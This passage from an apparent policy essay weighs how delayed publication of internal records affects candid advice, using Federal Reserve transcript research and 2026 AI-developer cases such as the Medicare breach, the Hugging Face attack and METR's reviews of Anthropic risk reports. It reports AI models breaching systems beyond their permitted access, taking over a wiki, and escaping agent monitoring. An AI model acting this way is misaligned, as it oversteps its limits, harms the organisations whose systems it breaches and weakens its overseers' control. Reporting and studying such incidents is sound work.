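*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the 1993 change. It found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, roughly as he had feared. The political scientists Gardner and Woolley, describing their own research on a London School of Economics blog in 2017, doubted that this finding was conclusive. Disagreement had been low to begin with, and the fall was small. New members had also made the committee more moderate, and Greenspan might have been seeking more agreement anyway.

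Gardner and Woolley studied every meeting from 1978 to 2007. They compiled a list of words and phrases that people use when they reason about a policy, and counted the sentences that contained them. The share rose from 14.3% before transcripts became public to 18.6% afterwards, but most of the rise came when Greenspan took over in August 1987, six years too early for publication to have caused it. After allowing for the chairman, the economy and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect on reasoning in either direction. Members initially used fewer contractions after publication, as people do when they speak more formally, but this largely wore off.

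Their results can be consistent with a fall in dissent, because a member who gives three careful reasons for agreeing with the chairman would be rated as deliberating well on a count of reasoning words. An average for the whole committee could also hide a change among its newcomers.

Hansen and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Meade and Stasavage's. Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in estimated dissent for the committee as a whole, only a difference between newcomers and veterans. When they repeated their comparison using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The evidence that publication reduced dissent is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made members' speech more scripted.

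Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, question whether less dissent means worse advice. They examined 5,570 of members' recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. The recommendations differed from the final decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents, so the voting record alone would miss most of the disagreement. After 1993, the rate of disagreement with the chairman fell by about ten percentage points among governors and about four among regional presidents.

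The paper then presents a statistical model of how members weigh their information, their policy leanings and their reputations. According to the model, publication made members more likely on average to give the right recommendation. Members knew observers would notice if they always wanted higher rates or always wanted lower ones, so they held back their biases to look competent. Publication improved recommendations in recessions, but secrecy led to better ones in booms.

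These estimates depend heavily on the model used, because whether each recommendation was right could not be observed and had to be inferred from economic conditions and the pattern of recommendations. Still, the explanation is plausible and applies to AI as well. Publication might make a manager who always finds an AI system ready on the planned launch date more careful, and the resulting fall in disagreement would be an improvement.

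They also found that regional presidents became more responsive to local unemployment after 1993, leaning further towards lower rates when their region was doing badly compared with the country. Publication seems to have led presidents to think about who would be reading, including people in their own regions.

Hansen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Hughes that found conformity among committee members when outsiders could observe their deliberations. Officials' own accounts conflict. In 1974 the US Supreme Court wrote, in a passage Prat quotes, that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". But the 25 former national security officials in the Presidential Records Act case reported no such effect. Neither account is very reliable, because people who want secrecy have a reason to exaggerate its benefits, and people who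 softened a memo may not admit it even to themselves.

On balance, the Federal Reserve evidence supports a modest version of Greenspan's warning. Debate became stiffer, and newcomers more careful about disagreeing with him. But he had told Congress that publication would make the meetings "nearly unproductive", and none of these studies found anything close to that.

### Keeping advice off the record

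Transcripts cover only the official meeting, so committee members who want to argue freely can meet beforehand and use the official meeting to read out what they have agreed. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, recalled that Chairman Alan Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their results. The committee broadly follows a federal law against unannounced meetings of the whole group, and most regional presidents work far from Washington. When the researchers left out the governors, whom Greenspan visited, their main results became stronger. Still, members may have asked by telephone some of the questions that disappeared from the transcripts after 1993.

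People can let messaging software destroy the record of what they write. In late January 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the messaging app Signal to write to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, about trade negotiations. Her phone was set to delete messages automatically. Her office received a request for the message on February 2 and did nothing about it for 15 months. In July 2025 the Commission replied that it could not find the message.

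The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, dated June 3, 2026, found maladministration. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, could not establish whether the phone had deleted the message before or after the request arrived. The Commission refused to tell her how long messages were kept before deletion, saying this would endanger security.

The Commission's defence had some merit. Automatic deletion limits what a hacker can steal, and the Commission said the message only repeated a position France had already made public. Its rules require staff to register a message only if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or if it may need follow-up. But once the message was deleted, nobody could check the Commission's description of it. The person who had requested the message also noticed a contradiction in the defence, because the Commission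 allowed Signal only for information that was already public. Leaking such information would have done little harm, so there was little reason to delete it.

Anjinho formally recommended that the Commission improve how it handles requests involving the offices of its president or other members. She also suggested that it keep any requested document until all appeals are over, even if its rules would not otherwise require this. She further suggested that it keep messages its members exchange with national leaders or ministers about its work for a reasonable period, including messages set to delete themselves.

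Only the second suggestion would help much with AI developers, because outsiders cannot request their memos, so a duty triggered by a request would never take effect. From the day a safety discussion began, a company would have to turn off automatic deletion for it or copy it to an archive.

Copying a lawyer into a discussion is a less obvious way to avoid publication, since the record survives but the company can claim that it contains legal advice. A judge can reject a false claim, but only after someone has sued.

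Record-keeping rules can't do much about two colleagues talking over lunch. Requiring people to write more down may even lead them to save their frankest remarks for conversation. Advisers still have a reason to put warnings in writing, which limits this shift. An executive can forget a conversation or deny that it took place, leaving the adviser with no record of the warning.

### Would safety staff at AI developers react the same way?

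The two researchers in the invented case most resemble the committee's newcomers. They have reputations to build, so in theory they would react strongly to publication, both by testing more carefully and by hesitating to contradict senior colleagues. But their position differs from a central banker's in several ways, and not all of these differences would change their reaction in the same direction.

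Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to fourteen years, and regional bank presidents have renewable five-year terms. An AI company can usually dismiss a researcher much more easily. Few companies train frontier models, so she may have to look for her next job at a direct competitor, where the person hiring could know everyone named in a safety memo she wrote. If the memo becomes public after five years, it may affect her for much of her career. One employer might see her as a troublemaker, while another might see her as someone who spotted a problem early.

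Staff who own shares in the company have another reason to stay quiet, since they may lose money if their memos embarrass the company when published. A longer delay would weaken this motive by giving them more time to sell. However, shares can discourage dissent even when every record stays confidential, because a warning that delays a launch may also lower the share price. Publication could partly offset this, because few people would want to be on record as approving a dangerous model they stood to profit from.

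The threat of lawsuits also gives AI developers a different starting point from the committee's. Before 1993, committee members thought nobody outside would ever read their exact words. Staff at AI developers can't assume that, after *Musk v. Altman* brought internal exchanges into open court and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents. If they already write with a future lawsuit in mind, a release date might change their behaviour less than it changed the committee's. But companies might react more strongly than their staff. A memo published while people can still sue over the decision gives the other side evidence it didn't have to request, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to tell researchers to put less in writing.

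Researchers might ignore that advice, because dissenters often want a record. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives in 2026 about poor monitoring looked far-sighted once the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who expects her memo to become public knows that it may vindicate her and that executives will have to explain why they ignored it, so she may write more frankly. She might also overstate the danger, as the adviser in Prat's example does, because people tend to forget a false alarm sooner than a missed disaster.

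The colleague who replied that the tests exaggerated the danger has more to lose. If he is right, the model causes no harm and few people will look up his memo, but if he is wrong, it will be the most damaging document in the file. Expected publication might therefore mainly discourage candour from people who think a model is safe, whereas defenders of confidentiality usually fear that it will silence people who think a model is dangerous. This would matter to a company because a chief executive who hears only warnings will soon stop taking them seriously.

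It may also take longer than five years to find out who was right. If the company never releases the model, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. If the company releases it and nothing happens, the warning may still have been reasonable, because a harm with a 5% chance usually doesn't occur. By Prat's reasoning, publication is most likely to distort advice when readers can see what an adviser said but cannot judge how it turned out, and readers of safety advice may be in that position for a long time.

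The largest difference is probably how easily people can avoid creating a record. Committee members had to speak into a microphone to take part in the policy discussion. A safety researcher can give advice in person instead of in a memo or chat message, and may never have to write anything. The committee's experience could therefore make a release rule look safer than it would be at a company that did not require staff to put their advice in writing.

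Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the prepared parts of a discussion and protecting the parts where people think aloud, a lesson that seems to carry over to AI developers. They point to the Bank of England, which agreed to publish, after eight years, transcripts of the day when its policymakers read out prepared statements, but not of the day when they debate freely. An AI developer could similarly publish its researchers' finished memos and the advisory group's recommendation, and keep the chat messages in which staff tried out ideas confidential for longer. But a company could then move its real arguments into the chat.

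### What the 1993 change cannot show

The change at the Federal Reserve allows a comparison between people who expected secrecy and people who expected publication after five years. It cannot show how they would have behaved with a delay of two years or ten, because no member ever spoke under either. Gardner and Woolley argue that if five years did no harm, the Bank of England's eight-year delay should be more than enough, which is reasonable because a longer delay should worry people less. But even if five years did little harm, an AI developer cannot infer whether two years would do much more, and the public would gain most from the shorter delay.

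The committee also published minutes before and after 1993, so its experience shows what happened when outsiders who already had a summary could also read members' exact words. Opening researchers' memos would be a bigger step for a company that currently publishes neither.

The committee also never tried case-by-case review. Its members knew roughly when their words would become public and that the Federal Reserve would remove very little. A safety researcher whose memo faced review might write as if it would be published next month, or she might trust the reviewer to protect her and write more freely than she would under a five-year rule. We can't tell from the transcripts which reaction would be more common.

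## What the public can still do with records released late

A long delay may protect frank advice, but the public can do less with an old record than with a new one. Outsiders might use a safety memo to change a decision, hold someone responsible for it, learn from an error or write history. The chance to change a decision can pass within weeks, though the memo can still be useful to historians decades later.

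### Changing a decision

Frontier developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An outsider would have needed the relevant memos within days to argue against that internal use. If they had been released on New Zealand's timetable for Cabinet papers, which also allows about six weeks, they might have come out only when Anthropic announced the model.

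A company has longer to change a decision to release a model, since it can still restrict or withdraw the model after launch. But customers soon come to depend on a model, and the company may already be working on its successor. If the company in the invented case withdrew its model two years after launch, a memo released after two years would become public just as the decision stopped mattering.

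Decisions about procedure can outlast any one model. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives in 2026 were worried about how the company monitored its tests, and a weakness in monitoring can carry over from one model to the next. Outsiders would have had months rather than years to use those emails before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Holding someone responsible

Knowing who made a bad decision is useful for as long as that person can still answer for it. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 but told the Australian government only on September 10, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. The incident did not come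 up when Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, according to *Culmea ironiei* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites reporting by Guardian Australia.

OpenAI's internal messages from those four weeks might show who knew about the breach, who wanted to tell the Australians and who preferred to wait. If the messages were released in 2028, the people involved might still work at OpenAI, and a regulator or court might still be able to act. By 2036, many of them would probably have left, and many legal claims would be too old to bring. The messages could also clear someone who had pressed for an early warning, which would help that person more in 2028 than in 2036.

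### Learning from errors

A technical lesson is useful to other developers only until they make the same mistake themselves. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack became public in July, the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI searched its earlier training runs and found the Medicare breach. Neither company would have had the same reason to look if Hugging Face had kept quiet for two years.

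OpenAI made much the same argument for sharing when it published six reports of unexpected model behaviour in September, writing that such examples may help identify problems other developers will meet "as their systems reach similar capabilities" (Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts &amp; deception*). Competitors may reach those capabilities within months, so a report released five years later would be of little technical use to them.

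Developers also have commercial reasons to wait. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The essay warns that withholding safety research makes companies repeat one another's work and release models that a rival's methods could have made safer. It describes much of its account of companies' motives as speculative. It also points out that preliminary findings can cause a false alarm, which is a fair reason for a *short* delay.

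Records of deliberations stay useful for longer than incident reports. An incident report can explain how a model got past a safeguard. The memo and reply in the invented case would show why a warning failed to persuade anyone, for example because the tests had raised too many false alarms before or because the launch date was already fixed. That will still be useful in ten years, when nobody uses the model, because companies will still have deadlines and sceptical managers.

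### Writing history

Historians lose little from a delay if the records survive. On April 29, 2026, the court in *Musk v. Altman* released an email exchange from June 2015 in which Altman set out a five-part plan to Elon Musk (The Verge, 2026). The release came too late to affect how the founders set up OpenAI, but the exchange was probably more interesting to readers in 2026 than it would have been in 2016, when few people had heard of the company. After a very long delay, however, historians can no longer question the people who wrote the records.

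### How long the facts took to come out in 2026

Facts are easier to release than arguments, but in 2026 even the facts often came out late. The table shows separately how long a developer took to discover an incident and how long it then took to tell an authority and the public. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to authority | Discovery to public | Internal argument made public |
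|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal (June 18) | Up to 55 days (by August 12) | At least 29 days (September 10) | About 6 weeks (late September) | The government's, but not OpenAI's |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face (weekend of July 11) | About 9 days (July 20) | Hugging Face had already told the police | 1 day (July 21); full reports after 37 days (August 26) | Some staff warnings, through a leak |
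| Anthropic, breaches during tests (from April) | — | — | — (disclosed July 30) | — |
| OpenAI, German wiki (earlier in 2026) | — | — | Weeks (September 5) | None known |
| OpenAI, incidents in its first misalignment reports (discovered May 25, July 9 and August 9) | — | — | 114, 69 and 38 days (September 16) | None known |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government (about October 1) | Under 48 hours, including notice | Under 48 hours from the event | By October 6 | None known |

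The Medicare dates come from Information Age and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It was already June 19 in Australia when the breach happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 20 as the day OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI named itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

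In the Medicare case, more time passed before OpenAI discovered the breach than between the discovery and the announcement. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that first, longer period. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

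OpenAI has since set itself targets for publishing incidents. Under the framework it announced on September 16, the target is within six business days if little investigation remains, and within twelve if a minor investigation is necessary. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that larger investigations have no fixed timetable. These include cases in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, so the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. State laws also set reporting deadlines, but only for the most serious incidents.

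Outside researchers uncovered the German wiki case without OpenAI's help. They found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant software developers' wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They published their report on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Any internal arguments for telling the public sooner are still confidential.

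### Facts without the arguments

The disclosure about the Hugging Face attack was the fullest of the year, but it contains little internal deliberation. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. The period examined therefore started too late to show how staff and executives had responded to those signs. The public knows something about their response only because reporters obtained the employees' emails.

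In the Medicare case, outsiders can read far more of the Australian government's deliberations than of OpenAI's. On November 23 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. They show a minister's staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and a Services Australia official planning to "seek agreement" that the company would publish nothing without mutual consent. He wrote this on September 18, 66 days before the release.

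Kwon's explanation is the only account of OpenAI's side. He told the inquiry that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. That may well be true, but an executive who preferred not to describe a month of internal argument would give the same summary, and nobody outside can tell which happened without the messages.

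### What courts release

Developers can promise to keep a memo confidential, but a court can order them to produce it. The records disclosed in *Musk v. Altman* went well beyond the company files that a release rule would normally cover. The jury saw entries from the personal journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about his reservations over turning the non-profit into a for-profit business (Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also became public, although Zuckerberg runs a different company.

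The lawyers for Musk and OpenAI chose exhibits to support their arguments about money and control, so many of the exhibits concern who founded OpenAI, who paid for it and who would run it. The lawyers raised safety when it helped their side. Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to prioritise AI safety as its charter required (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety protocols, and Musk did not seem to recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for the document describing a model's tests and limits (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

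The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The trial gave the public a vivid but incomplete picture of how the company argued. Lawyers on both sides had chosen the exhibits to win a different dispute, so readers could not tell from them whether OpenAI generally listened to its safety staff.

### What legislatures release

A legislature can question executives in public and order a government to hand over documents. The Australian inquiry got an apology and an explanation for the delay from OpenAI within a month of the company's email. But Altman declined to appear, and Kwon promised to answer some technical questions later. Executives who answer such questions describe deliberations from memory or from notes that lawyers have probably checked.

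The government released the documents of November 23 because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. She had less success with another request. iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy* reports that the communications minister refused to comply with a Senate order for documents on Australia's social media ban, because releasing them could harm the government's position in two court cases. The government released records that mainly embarrassed OpenAI and withheld records that might have weakened its own legal defence. Two examples do not prove a pattern, but a minister has an obvious motive to behave this way.

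Developers' letters to officials can also become public sooner than their internal memos. By June 2026, Australia's industry department had released a December 2025 email from an OpenAI representative that included drafts of an announcement (DISR, 2026). The email was about publicity rather than safety, but a safety memo attached to a similar email would also have been subject to a records request.

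### Whistleblowers and leaks

Protected whistleblowers can give a record to officials, who can act on it before a launch and help change the decision, but California exempts such reports from public disclosure.

A leak to a reporter can be just as quick and reaches the public, but it exposes the source to dismissal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists media leaks as misconduct. People who leak anyway tend to feel strongly about the subject, so leaked records probably contain more warnings than reassurances. In the invented case, the researchers might leak their memo, but their colleague would have little reason to leak a reply saying the tests exaggerated the danger.

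Leaks can correct an official account within days. At the hearing on October 6, a member of parliament asked Kwon whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to draft the email about the Medicare breach. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. The point was small, Kwon had been careful not to sound certain, and the report relied on an unnamed source.

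### What a promise of confidentiality is worth

Because of these routes, no developer can honestly promise its researchers permanent confidentiality. It can promise only not to publish their memos voluntarily. A researcher deciding how frankly to write should therefore compare a ten-year rule with the current small chance that her words will come out at any moment, in an order someone else chooses.

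Courts and reporters see very few of the many messages written inside large companies, though, so most researchers can still expect that nobody outside the company will ever read a particular memo. A rule that opened every memo would change that.

When part of a file has already come out through a lawsuit or a leak, releasing the rest later can also correct the impression the first part left. If the researchers' warning leaked in 2027 and the full file opened in 2032, readers could then see the colleague's reply and judge whether the warning had been as strong as it first looked. Until then, they would have spent five years believing that an unnamed colleague had ignored it.

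### Does late release still deter?

Supporters of long periods can answer that a record does some good before anyone reads it. If executives know that the public will eventually see why they overruled a warning, they may think harder before overruling one. This is the discipline effect applied to decision-makers rather than advisers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for disclosure in general, citing a 2005 finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit.

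In one of the Australian messages, dated September 19, an adviser to the minister suggested informing the country's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The adviser expected awkward questions and wanted a good answer. But those questions would come within days or weeks, just as an audit normally comes while the employee still has the job. Neither example is much evidence about a release ten years away.

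An executive has less to fear from records that will be released many years later, because she may have left by then. Suppose that one in ten executives leaves each year. Of those who approved a risky AI release, 59% would still be in their posts after five years, 35% after ten and 7% after twenty-five. The threat of losing a job or a bonus, which is probably the strongest deterrent, therefore shrinks quickly as the delay grows. Some deterrent remains after executives leave, since people care about their reputations in retirement and the company can still suffer.

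OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this reply only modest support. Its leaders had watched a jury read Brockman's journal in May, so they knew by August that outsiders might one day examine their decisions closely. The company still waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. After weeks of public criticism, it reported the New South Wales incident within 48 hours. Kwon partly credited new real-time monitoring, so criticism cannot explain the whole improvement, and nobody can count the bad decisions that fear of exposure may have prevented. Still, prompt publicity seems to have influenced the company more than the prospect of later disclosure.

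An executive can also avoid the deterrent by explaining in person why she rejected a memo. The file released in 2037 would then contain the warning and the launch date, but no record of her reasons.

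## Who can examine the records while they are closed

The public can learn something from a confidential record before it opens if an outsider reads it and reports on it. In the invented case, a reviewer sworn to secrecy could read the two researchers' memo in the week of the launch and announce that staff had serious doubts about the safeguards, without explaining how to get around them. People would learn of the dispute years before a fixed confidentiality period ended, but they would have to trust the reviewer's account.

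Three standing arrangements of this kind exist or will begin soon.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The Risk Report, almost unredacted | The reviewer, except for confidential information | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days |
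| Illinois audit | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, unredacted | The developer, which redacts the auditor's report | Yearly from 2028, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | The evaluators, subject to narrow redactions | Began in October 2026 |

### Anthropic's external review

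Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and its redactions leave readers unable to judge whether its conclusions are right. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

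The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report heavily redacted, so no single person can block that finding. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Reviewers must have experience testing dangerous AI capabilities, and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close relative or partner who works there. They receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic cannot withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information to themselves but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

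Reviewers also have to judge the redactions in the public version. Anthropic asks them whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it has weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. The last question is particularly useful because a reviewer can warn readers that a redacted passage is the reason for a dispute without revealing what it says.

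However, the reviewer is entitled only to the finished report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions, but it does not promise to share staff comments on the draft. In the invented case, a reviewer under these terms could assess the company's justification for the launch without knowing about the researchers' memo.

### What published reviews said about redactions

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Updates*. In the first, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

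METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined five redacted passages about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and teach the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see only a redaction and its label can't correct such an error.

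Anthropic gave the reviewers the report and a draft of an internal team's critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. It also told them that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. METR published that admission and said it now thought other experiments in the report were somewhat more likely to contain undiscovered errors.

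METR's next review covered the beliefs of Anthropic's staff, which are closer to deliberation. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had contacted them for clarification. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five never directly gave the answer Anthropic reported, so the company's summary was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

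METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and relied on other evidence. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. A reviewer who sees only summaries can miss the same things as a reader of the public report.

That section of the report contained no redactions for METR to judge, but Anthropic had left out much of the underlying evidence, and METR did not assess whether those omissions were justified. A duty to review redactions therefore does little about omissions, and the company in the invented case could avoid the duty by never mentioning the memo.

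### Reviews that the developer could block

In the March and May reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. METR reworded one minor criticism in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, but said the change did not affect its main conclusions. METR could also tell people that a review was under way, which gave it some protection against a veto because people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

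Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under similar terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They saw only the internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not redact the review.

For the automated-research section of the same report, METR had much better access, and Anthropic could only redact its review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

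A longer METR study published the same day found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff had interviewed researchers and seen test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

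McCandlish's reason is serious, but the result shows the main weakness of confidential review. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A reviewer's word is less useful when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence, so in those cases readers need to see the evidence or at least hear from a second reviewer.

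The dispute could also affect whether Anthropic must undergo outside review. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing it is one of the two conditions that make such review compulsory. If Anthropic concluded otherwise, METR could say it disagreed but could not publish the evidence that might prove it right. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

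### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

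Anthropic can still have some information removed, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

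This arrangement gives an outsider a better chance than the other two of finding the researchers' memo while it still matters. An evaluator could come across the memo or hear about it from one of the researchers' colleagues, so nobody would have to submit it for review. However, the exception for legally privileged material could still keep METR from seeing a discussion if a manager had copied in a lawyer.

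Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less. At the lowest level, the nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio's own rule requires its public reports to state when it had too little access to a model, but readers will not see that statement if the developer blocks the report.

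OpenAI's progress is less clear. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking its system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported on October 22. Two OpenAI employees had raised a closely related concern in their emails to executives, but a test of the system cannot show how the executives dealt with that warning.

METR and Redwood had the same difficulty with the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the days around the attack. METR had published its ideas on July 28 about what investigators should ask in such cases and what access they might need. A reviewer can set out those terms in advance, but a company that invites the reviewer voluntarily can choose narrower ones.

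### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly has required yearly audits from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the relevant section of the Act and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

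That section includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking whether the invented company honestly called its safeguards strong would therefore have good grounds to ask for the researchers' memo. The Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, though the company might argue that the memo does not qualify.

The developer can make the auditor read everything on its premises and can forbid her to take notes, make copies or keep anything. These limits protect trade secrets, but if the developer later disputed her memory of a memo, she would have nothing to show a court or a journalist. The Act also does not require her to comment on the developer's redactions, although Anthropic asks its own reviewers to judge the redactions it makes.

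Compliance is also a narrower question than safety. A company could follow its own framework exactly, overrule the researchers for poor reasons and still pass the audit.

### Can a reviewer stay independent?

In all three arrangements, the developer chooses the reviewer. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to lose a review. But much of its work depends on developers giving it access, and a reviewer that is too critical may not be invited back.

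METR's record is mostly reassuring on this point, since it publicly reported an error in Anthropic's account of its survey while Anthropic still had a veto. In March, May and November, METR also accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. That conclusion may well have been right, but without the evidence an outsider cannot tell whether METR sincerely agreed or was being polite.

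The size of the review team is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its plan to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. Six people with access to everything would have to choose what to read, and they could easily miss a memo that nobody mentioned to them. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

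Reviews can also arrive after the decision they concern. METR began its review of the February report on March 6 and published it on May 8, months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Its November review covered models that Anthropic already had in July. These delays are short compared with any period fixed by law, but METR's findings came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6. An embedded team might do better if it can share its findings before a launch.

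### What developers show when the public is not watching

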